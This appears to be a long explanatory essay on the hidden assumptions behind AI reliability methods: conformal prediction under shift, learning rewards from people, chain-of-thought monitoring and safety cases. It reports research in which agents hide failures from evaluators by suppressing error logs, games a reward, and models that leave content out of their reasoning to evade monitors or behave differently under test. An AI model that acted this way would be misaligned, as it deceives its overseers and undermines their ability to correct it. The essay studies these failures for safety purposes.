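Suppose the robot's brakes wear down by December and every error doubles. The ten test stops would give errors of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 18, 24 and 40 cm, and only six of these are within the 12 cm threshold. Coverage would fall to roughly 60%, but the software would still report ranges of the same width, so users couldn't detect the change from its output.

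Theorists usually state this assumption prominently. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), for example, mentions it in the abstract. The assumption becomes hidden when someone describes the result only as "a distribution-free guarantee."

### Coverage on average and coverage for each person

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only about the average across all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Under a 95% guarantee, the ranges can be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as those for older patients are right often enough to keep the overall rate at 95%. Statisticians call this average guarantee *marginal coverage*. Patients would prefer *conditional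 coverage*, a 95% chance of a correct range for someone with their age, history and symptoms.

Proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman had already shown that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. When the inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce ranges of infinite expected length for almost every input. This is because no calibration patient matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that people exactly like the new patient react differently from people who are only similar.

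Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, with 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to guarantee 99.5% coverage overall. Then at most 0.5% of all patients get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to one such group, they are at most 5% of that group. But a 99.5% range is usually much wider than a 95% range. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this if it has to achieve 95% coverage in every such group under every distribution.

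The result leaves several options open. A doctor can list groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and calibrate separately for each. For larger collections of groups, a method from Barber and colleagues works well if the collection is simple enough for the amount of data. If outcomes change smoothly from one patient to similar ones, coverage for individual patients becomes achievable as the data grow. Each option needs outside knowledge, either of how smoothly outcomes vary or of which groups matter. For example, a warehouse engineer has to think of wet floors in order to calibrate for them.

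A useless method can also satisfy even the strictest version of the guarantee. For each patient, it returns the set of all possible outcomes with probability 95% and an empty set otherwise. Each patient's set then has exactly a 95% chance of containing the true outcome, but it gives no information about the patient.

### The same questions at a different temperature

The proof compares scores, and a score depends on both the model and the question. Discussions of exchangeability usually concern changes in the outside world, such as new patients or a busier warehouse, but two studies from 2026 kept the questions the same and changed only how the model produced its probabilities.

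In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two settings that operators often adjust after calibration. One is numerical precision, which operators lower to save memory by storing the model's weights with fewer bits. The other is temperature, which divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities. A low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme.

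Changing a model's temperature after calibration can remove the correct answer from the prediction set, even though the model still ranks the answers in the same order. Suppose a question has four possible answers with logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the second is correct. Its probability is 26% at a temperature of 2 and 12% at 0.5. If engineers calibrate at a temperature of 2 and find that the set should contain every answer above 20%, the set includes the correct answer at that temperature but not at 0.5.

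Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on four sets of questions, at three levels of precision and four temperatures. In their main experiment, each model ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. They calibrated it either in that setting or in one of the other eleven, with a target of 90% coverage. The table shows average coverage over the eight models. The last column uses the least favourable calibration setting for each model.

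| Questions | Calibrated in the same setting | Calibrated in another setting, average | Calibrated in another setting, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 classes) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing an action on a phone) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

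On MMLU-Pro, the lowest figure for a single model was 0.443. The sets also shrank from an average of seven answers to about four, so the system would seem more decisive to a user even though it had become less reliable.

The effect depends a lot on the questions and the model. For one model on DBPedia-14, calibrating in other settings raised average coverage from 0.908 to 0.946. Coverage fell most when models were used at low temperatures. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four temperatures at 4-bit precision, coverage on MMLU-Pro fell only to 0.842. They conclude that changing either temperature or precision is enough to reduce coverage, but their averages always include calibration settings that differ in both, so they don't isolate the effect of precision.

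The models have at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be affected less or more, but the calculation about temperature applies to a model of any size. Doula and Mühlhäuser point out that researchers normally calibrate and test in the same setting. Such tests make the assumption true, as random splits of a data set do, so they cannot reveal this failure.

### The same questions after other agents have answered

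Language models increasingly work in teams and read one another's answers. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% when they repeated the questions with six invented messages from other agents, all supporting the same wrong answer.

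Most of the drop in coverage came from correct answers whose probability fell below the threshold. In one run, the messages pushed the correct answer out of the set in about 20% of cases and into it in about 3%. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B.

Hu and Su also tested a single predictor that averages the four models' probabilities. Its overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%, but in one band of low-confidence questions it fell from 87% to 47%. This band contained a tenth of the questions, just above the point where the correct answer is too improbable to enter the set. The theorems about conditional coverage do not explain this drop, because coverage in the band was close to the 90% target when the models answered alone.

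The failure can affect what a system does. Hu and Su applied a published safety rule under which the system acts by itself if the set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. On 12% of the questions where the messages changed the predictor's first choice from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71%.

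Hu and Su acknowledge that these results do not contradict the theorem, because the calibration scores came from models that had not read any messages. The presence of other agents does not by itself cause the failure, since coverage rose to about 94% when the messages disagreed with one another or all favoured the correct answer. The experiment shows that using the same questions is not enough. The scores have to come from the same process, which for a language model includes the rest of the prompt.

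### Reweighting the calibration cases

Statisticians have developed several ways to keep a guarantee when conditions change. The best known, weighted conformal prediction, is for changes in the mix of inputs. It weights each calibration case by the probability of its input in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones.

Suppose the two largest errors in the robot's calibration set, 12 and 20 cm, came from stops on a wet floor. Wet stops made up 20% of all stops in September and will make up 60% in December. Each wet stop then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each dry stop a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The method adds the new stop to the list with its own weight and an infinite score, then finds the smallest score for which the stops at or below it have at least 80% of the total weight.

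- If the new stop is on a dry floor, the total weight is 10.5. Scores up to 12 cm account for 67% of it and scores up to 20 cm for 95%, so the threshold rises from 12 to 20 cm.
- If it is on a wet floor, the total is 13. All ten calibration scores together account for only 77%, so the threshold is infinite and the range includes every distance. Two wet stops were too few to say anything useful.

According to Gibbs and Candès, this method requires that someone know the ratio of probabilities or estimate it very accurately, and that the relationship between inputs and true answers stay the same. Worn brakes violate the second condition because a stop on a wet floor in December differs from one in September.

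The ratio is especially hard to estimate for text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, call it infeasible to estimate directly from prompts. Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, trains a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and derives the weights from the classifier's output. It also replaces the new prompt's own weight with one calculated from the calibration data, so that the sets don't grow to include every answer. Lin and colleagues report more reliable coverage than standard conformal prediction gives on questions from unfamiliar subjects. The method needs a batch of prompts from the new subject, but no answers to them.

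Reweighting can't repair the failure that Hu and Su found. The questions are the same before and after, so every weight is 1 and the method changes nothing. Engineers could treat the other agents' messages as part of the input, but they would then need to know how probable each combination of messages is. Hu and Su argue that no fixed probabilities exist if an adversary writes the messages.

### Limiting how far conditions can drift

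Another approach allows for changing conditions and calculates how far coverage could fall as a result. In the simplest setting, all calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another. If no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between the two distributions, coverage can fall by at most 5 points, from 90% to 85%. The largest difference in any event's probability is called the *total variation distance*.

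Barber and colleagues later extended this idea to data that drift gradually. Their method gives more weight to calibration cases the designer expects to resemble the new one, such as the most recent. Lin and colleagues explain that the possible loss of coverage depends on the weights and on the total variation distance, which nobody can estimate without the true answers for the new cases. Gibbs and Candès describe a related method that chooses a more cautious threshold in advance, but it needs a limit on how much the old and new distributions differ.

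These results still help because they show that a small drift does only limited damage. An engineer who measures brake wear every week might be able to justify a limit on the drift. It is much harder to see how anyone could justify one for the messages a language model will read next month.

### Correcting the threshold as answers arrive

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that extensions of this kind no longer help when the shift is unknown and can be arbitrarily large. For that situation Gibbs and Candès offer *adaptive conformal inference*, which learns from its own misses. It replaces the fixed miss rate *α* with a working value *α*_*t*, and updates it after every round:

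*α*_(*t*+1) = *α*_*t* + *γ*(*α* − err_*t*),

where err_*t* is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not. The step size *γ* controls how quickly the method reacts. With *α* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.005, each hit raises the working value by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045. A lower value produces larger sets. The changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine hits.

Gibbs and Candès prove that this works for any sequence of data, even one an opponent chooses. If the working value falls below 0, the set includes every answer, so the next round is a hit and the value rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and the value falls. The working value therefore stays between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. Its total change over *T* rounds is *γ* times the difference between *αT* and the number of misses, so that difference must also stay small. With these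 settings and a starting value of 0.1, the average miss rate is within 181/*T* of the target, which is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and less than 2 after 10,000.

The method was tested on the volatility of 12 stocks. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with a fixed miss rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows.

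Online conformal prediction has to receive the true answer after each round. A stock forecast can be checked the next day, and a robot can measure how far it rolled. But nobody supplies the answer when people can't check it, such as whether an AI agent's plan contains a flaw that no reviewer noticed. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a system that learns the true answer only in rounds when it asks for it instead of making a prediction. This system needs fewer answers, but someone still has to supply them.

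The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so a trivial rule can satisfy it. For a target of 90%, the rule can return every possible answer nine times, return no answer the tenth time, and repeat. It ignores the data and is right exactly 90% of the time. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a rule of this kind in an appendix, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses one as a baseline, with "perfect validity but practically useless" predictions.

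Adaptive conformal inference guarantees an average miss rate over the long run. As *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out, this by itself doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any particular time. If a system makes 1,000 predictions with a 10% miss rate, all 100 misses could come in a row, and extra caution at other times wouldn't undo the harm they caused. Gibbs and Candès show that the method has roughly the right coverage at most individual steps, but this result assumes that the drift is small and the predictor has a certain simple form.

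A very tight long-run guarantee can make individual predictions worse. Suppose conditions never change and a perfect method has a 10% chance of missing in each round. Over a million rounds, chance alone makes the number of misses vary by about 300 either side of 100,000. Adaptive conformal inference with the settings above must stay within 181 of that target, so it sometimes has to widen or narrow its sets even though conditions haven't changed.

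In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) studied algorithms that must keep the gap between average and target coverage within a set limit on every sequence of data. If the limit shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*, one algorithm can meet it and, on stable data, still approach the right coverage at each step at the same rate as split conformal prediction. If the limit shrinks faster, no algorithm can do both.

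### Calibrating for a list of possible settings

When the deployed system may change, engineers can calibrate for each version they expect. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrate separately in each of their twelve settings and use the threshold that gives the largest sets. If each threshold is valid in its own setting, this one is valid in all of them. On MMLU-Pro, this method restored average coverage to about 92%.

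The sets then contained 7.5 answers on average, compared with 7.1 when the engineers knew the setting in advance. The increase was small because the setting in use was already close to the worst case. It was larger elsewhere, such as for one model on DBPedia-14, where the average set grew from 3.5 classes to 6.0.

The guarantee covers only the twelve listed combinations of precision and temperature, not a thirteenth that an operator adds later. Hu and Su's repair has the same limitation. They restored coverage to 90% by recalibrating on questions that came with unanimous wrong messages, but engineers would have to know in advance which questions would arrive with such messages. The sets also grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four answers. Under the safety rule, the system then acted by itself on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 45% when the models answered alone.

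In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a certified threshold for each known set of conditions and a more cautious one for anything unfamiliar. They state that the certified guarantee cannot extend to shifts nobody has seen, so they report how often the method fails instead.

They also tested a rule that answers only when the conformal set contains a single option. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among the answered questions. Under changed conditions, the rule exceeded that rate in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, compared with 3 to 5 for their own method. Conformal prediction does not guarantee that target, even in stable conditions. If half of all sets contain one option, and every set that omits the correct answer is in that half, then 90% coverage means a 20% error rate among the answers the system acts on.

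## What do methods that learn from people assume about what people see and want?

Conformal prediction needs someone who knows the true answers. For many tasks, nobody can write down what a good outcome is, and attempts to do so go wrong. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent got a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the course. Researchers have therefore built methods that infer goals from people's behaviour, or from their judgements of an agent's work. Designers who use these methods don't have to write values down, but they do have to assume something about how people's choices relate to their values, and about what people could see when they chose.

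### One behaviour, four explanations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function a person is pursuing from their behaviour. Most versions assume that the person acts optimally, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred without any such assumption.

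They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with the policy if applying *p* to *R* produces it.

Suppose the warehouse robot learns from a forklift driver who drives through crowded aisles slowly in the morning and fast at the end of the shift. At least four pairs fit this behaviour.

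| Explanation | What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | What a robot with the same goal would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Exactly what the driver does: 1 point for each observed action, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the most points | Go slowly in the morning and fast in the evening |
| Anti-rational | The opposite: −1 point for each observed action, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the fewest points | Go fast in the morning and slowly in the evening |
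| Indifferent | Nothing: 0 points for every action | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
| Ordinary | To go slowly near people at all times | Well in the morning, impatiently when tired | Go slowly at all times |

Watching the driver for longer would not resolve the ambiguity, which remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly in every situation. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can output that policy regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

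### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Learners usually escape from no-free-lunch theorems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any compatible pair contains the policy, since a program can apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
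2. A programmer who has the policy can build the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs in a few more lines. The rational pair needs only "give 1 point if the action matches the policy" and "take the action with the most points".
3. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
4. A reasonable explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. This probably takes extra information, so the explanation is longer.

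The first three steps hold for any programming language with short basic operations, but the last is a conjecture. For the forklift driver the ordinary explanation is short too, but a full account of a real person would have to cover hundreds of biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates the buyers' preferences from this bias has to specify the strength of the bias for each product.

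Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its opposite. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The paper's poker example shows that this can matter even when nobody is behaving strangely. Alice has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These two goals are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it examined the cards or Bob's behaviour. But the observer would need to know what each variable stands for, and working that out is much the same problem as finding truth in a language model's activations.

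### How much do modest assumptions achieve?

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and still hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer what people want.

Some assumptions cost very little. If people seldom do the reverse of what they want, the anti-rational explanation is out. It is harder to choose between the rational driver and the tired one. The usual assumption, *noisy rationality*, is that a person picks option A over option B with probability

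1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*V*_A − *V*_B))),

where *V*_A and *V*_B are the values of the options to that person, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If the driver goes fast on nine evenings out of ten and *β* is 1, the formula implies that going fast is worth about 2.2 points more than going slowly. Random mistakes average out, but a mistake that someone makes every evening looks like a preference.

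Designers can include particular biases in the model instead. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences together with false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. A few actions are often consistent with several sets of preferences, but the model still reproduces the range of explanations that people give. The designers chose which biases to include. They tested the method in simple grid worlds, assuming that people are good at judging others' preferences in familiar settings.

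Another approach is to learn people's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising. Its planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a person who errs systematically. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) has the same aim. This approach weakens the assumption but doesn't remove it, because the starting point determines which of the explanations that fit the person's behavior the method is likely to find.

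*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that observing a person and wrongly assuming they are rational can lead to worse conclusions than not observing them at all. It also finds that irrational behaviour, correctly modelled, provides additional information about what a person wants. The formula above shows how this is possible. Someone who always picks the better option reveals only which one is better, but someone who picks it 60% of the time when it is worth 0.4 points more, and 99% of the time when it is worth 4.6 points more, also reveals how much better it is.

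A simple compromise is to keep the formula and fit *β* to each person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tests this on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and optimism. It compares the approach with fixing *β* at 1 and with using a perfect model of the bias, which the researchers have only because they programmed the bias themselves.

Modest assumptions are therefore enough to rule out absurd explanations, but not to tell whether a persistent habit is a mistake or a preference. A robot that learns from the forklift driver has to make that distinction correctly.

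### From behaviour to comparisons

Most language model developers use a more direct source, people's opinions of the model's work. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), evaluators compare two records of what an agent did and pick the better one. A program infers a reward function from many such choices, and the agent trains to maximise it.

The usual model of these choices is again noisy rationality. The formula is the same, except that each option's value is now the record's *return*, meaning its total discounted reward. With *β* = 1, evaluators have an 88% probability of choosing a record whose return is 2 points higher. The calculation also works backwards, so a program that sees them choose one record 88% of the time can infer the 2-point difference. With unlimited comparisons, it can recover every return except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect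 which policy is best.

This result requires the evaluator to see everything that affects the return. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that this is often false. For example, ChatGPT's users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it has read.

In their model, the agent sees the full state of the environment and the evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator uses that part to form a belief about what happened, then compares the average returns that the belief implies. If developers ignore this and apply the standard method, the program learns how good each record *looks* to the evaluator, and the agent then trains to look good.

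Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this goes wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent's policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates its return by more on average.
- **Overjustification:** the agent's policy has a lower true return than the best policy, and the evaluator underestimates its return by less on average. The agent gives up some real value in order to make a good impression.

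Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Both concern only the evaluator's errors and the returns.

### A log with the failures missing

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent can install two pieces of software for a user. The first installation always works and earns 1 point. The agent can then stop or attempt the second, which earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. It can also attempt the second with error messages switched off, in which case a failure leaves no trace in the log, which is all the evaluator sees. A hidden failure loses 6 points instead of 5 because the user would have wanted to know about it.

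Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the first installation, the evaluator considers it equally likely that the agent stopped there (1 point) and that it hid a failure (1 − 5 − 1 = −5 points), so it values the outcome at −2 points on average. A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4 points. Hiding a failure therefore raises the evaluator's estimate by 2 points but lowers the actual value by 1 point.

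| Policy | True average return | Average return as it looks to the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after the first installation | 1 | −2 |
| Attempt the second, with errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt the second, with errors switched off | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent learns to switch the errors off, which is deceptive inflation. It would learn to leave them on only if the evaluator thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6, or about 83%.

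Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always help. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The best policy is then to stop after the first installation, which returns 1 point. But the evaluator values stopping at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4 points. Attempting the second installation with full logging is worth −2.5 points, and the evaluator values it correctly. The agent therefore learns a behavior called overjustification, in which it attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the visible failure shows that it has hidden nothing.

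Lang and colleagues assume that a given state always produces the same observation. They prove that at least one of the two failures must then occur whenever the best policy doesn't look best and the policy that training favours isn't truly best. The difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The favoured policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the favoured policy. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate than the best policy, a lower average underestimate, or both.

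The theorem also covers some methods presented as doing without one component. For example, the title of Hejna and Sadigh's paper on inverse preference learning describes learning from preferences "without a Reward Function". Lang and colleagues show that this method leads to the same two failures, because the reward is still implicit in the trained policy and still comes from people with a partial view.

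These examples are deliberately small, and real evaluators are not noisily rational. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. They cite experiments in which language models learned deceptive behaviour from evaluators who had a partial view or too little time, and an early case in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

### When does it help to model the partial view?

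Developers could give the learning program a description of what evaluators see and believe. If that description is exact, the program can search for returns that explain the evaluators' choices under those beliefs. Sometimes only one set of returns fits, up to a constant. When several fit, Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the returns that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees.

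The installation example has such an ambiguity. When the second installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent switched the errors off. Both cases are truly worth 11 points. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the comparisons fix only their average, so values of 1 for success with the errors left on and 21 for success with them off fit just as well. A program that learns those values will train the agent to switch the errors off, even though its model of the evaluator is perfect.

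In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for calculations. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. There is still no ambiguity, because a return is the sum of the rewards at each step, and the other records limit those rewards so tightly that only one solution remains. Under the standard method, an agent that the evaluator distrusts learns to print a long log that the user does not want. With a program that models the evaluator's beliefs, it learns to use the better default setting.

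Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators, in four versions. The standard method never found the best policy. Modelling the evaluators' partial view found it in three versions but failed in the one with a 50% success rate described above, where the agent still learned to switch the errors off. In one of the three successes, the theory predicted a remaining ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck.

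The improved method depends on knowing the evaluators' beliefs. The researchers set these themselves in the simulations, but real beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody holds beliefs about every detail of a complex system. Another of the paper's theorems shows that small errors about these beliefs do limited damage where there is no ambiguity. Where there is ambiguity, developers need more information, and it may be better to spend money on showing evaluators the whole record for some comparisons.

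Lang and colleagues handle this assumption well. They state in their abstract that earlier analyses assumed evaluators could see everything, and that the improved method requires developers to know what evaluators can see.

### Does training produce what the objective describes?

Even perfect feedback would provide only an objective for training. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the common belief that a trained model satisfies its objective the *objective satisfaction assumption*. Their formal version requires that no possible function could do better on the objective than the trained model, measured over everything the model will encounter in use.

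They divide the shortfall into three errors, none of which can be negative:

- *Approximation error* arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function.
- *Estimation error* arises because developers train on a finite sample instead of on everything the model will encounter.
- *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before it finds the best settings for that sample.

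The assumption holds only if all three are zero, and in practice none is. A single misclassified image violates it, so a violation alone is little evidence of danger. Estimation error is the most worrying of the three because it changes what the model learns to do, as with the Waterbirds networks that learned to rely on the background.

Maier and colleagues also argue that such gaps could lead to a loss of human control if developers optimise general-purpose systems strongly enough, and that developers therefore need a limit. That conclusion depends on further premises about how the gaps behave under strong optimisation and what capable agents would pursue. The narrower point alone shows that developers still need to check the trained model, even when the objective is good.

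### Reading the model's reasoning

One way to check a model is to read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Developers typically have one advanced AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This seems to solve the problem of the evaluator having only a partial view, because an agent that plans to hide a failure may write down that plan.

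Monitoring a model's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour only if the written reasoning shows what drives the behaviour. This is an assumption about what people can observe. It requires that the model needs to write out its reasoning to do difficult things, and that it doesn't adjust what it writes to suit a reader. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends the method alongside other safeguards, and states in the abstract that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

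Encouraging evidence for the second part came in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. By the end of the year, both parts looked weaker. In AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor models and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

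AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but had difficulty keeping this up over very long texts. AISI tested this only by explicitly telling models to do it, so the results don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

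In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better or have certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what their reasoning contains. They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

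Ordinary improvements to models weaken the assumption, so a developer needs to test a monitor again on each new model.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This training improved monitoring for all three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been altered in this way.

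The paper describes the training objective as needing "no labels or monitor", which is true of the reward. But the objective still assumes that reasoning that better predicts the output also better reveals what a supervisor needs to know. Reasoning that states the answer in advance predicts it perfectly without giving the reason for it. Monitoring tests outside the objective suggest that the assumption holds for the models tested.

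## How do safety cases and developers' safety frameworks handle their assumptions?

A decision to deploy an AI system usually relies on several methods, such as capability tests, a monitor and human review, so it depends on the assumptions behind all of them. A *safety case* brings the methods and their assumptions together in a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six British industries use them. Reviewers can challenge each assumption in a safety case, but only if the author writes it down. Most AI developers' published safety policies state few of their assumptions. In an unusually explicit safety case from Google DeepMind, outside reviewers found important assumptions that lacked adequate evidence.

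### Where an assumption appears in a safety case

Safety engineers build a case from a few kinds of parts. For the warehouse alarm, they might look like this:

- **Claim:** "The alarm will catch most near misses in this warehouse over the next six months."
- **Evidence:** "The alarm caught 38 of 40 recorded near misses."
- **Warrant**, the reason why the evidence supports the claim: "Future near misses will resemble the recorded ones."
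- **Defeater**, a reason that would undo a step in the argument: "All 40 recordings show people walking upright, but workers also crouch."

A sales brochure would probably contain only the claim and the evidence, leaving the warrant as a hidden assumption. Writing the warrant down makes it much easier to think of the crouching worker. The supplier can answer a defeater with new evidence, a better alarm or a narrower claim, or it can assess the remaining risk and openly accept it.

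Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments that developers could make for the safety of advanced AI. Developers can argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (*inability*), that it could not do so given the safeguards around it (*control*), or that it could but will not (*trustworthiness*). In the fourth argument, *deference*, people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Before making any of these arguments, developers have to justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model or that business customers will follow the terms of service.

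### A warning sign for each assumption

A warrant that holds today may fail next year. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a way to prepare for this, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. It has five steps:

1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Identify the ones that could plausibly fail within the planning period.
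3. Choose a *signpost* for each of these, an event or threshold that would show that the assumption is in trouble.
4. Plan *shaping actions*, which make the failure less likely.
5. Plan *hedging actions*, which prepare for the failure in case it happens anyway.

Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, and a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Phoning to reserve a table is a shaping action. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

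For the warehouse alarm, the stationarity assumption could fail. The alarm normally causes about one needless stop a week, so the supplier could choose three in one day as a signpost. Keeping the aisles clear would be a shaping action, and programming the robot to slow to walking pace whenever someone disables the alarm would be a hedging action.

When RAND applied the method to a draft of future Army doctrine, its researchers and the draft's writers agreed on 23 underlying assumptions, eight of which the documents had left implicit. For example, the draft assumed that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons.

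Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. This is a serious problem for AI developers who use test results as signposts, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

### The assumptions behind capability tests

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list ten assumptions behind this argument and call the list incomplete. Evaluators usually test a *proxy task* in place of the dangerous one. Failing the proxy shows safety only if every model that could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy, but a model may be able to do the dangerous task in a way the proxy doesn't test.

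For future models, developers look for *precursor capabilities*, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. They plan to stop when they find these precursors. The table gives Barnett and Thiergart's assessment of each assumption in 2024.

| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
| --- | --- |
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm | Perhaps for misuse by people, but this is much harder for a model acting on its own |
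| A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot do the dangerous ones | Perhaps for misuse, but it is unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| Evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities | Perhaps for misuse, but it is unclear how for a model acting on its own |
| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way the next models could cause harm | Not yet for misuse, and not feasible for models acting on their own |
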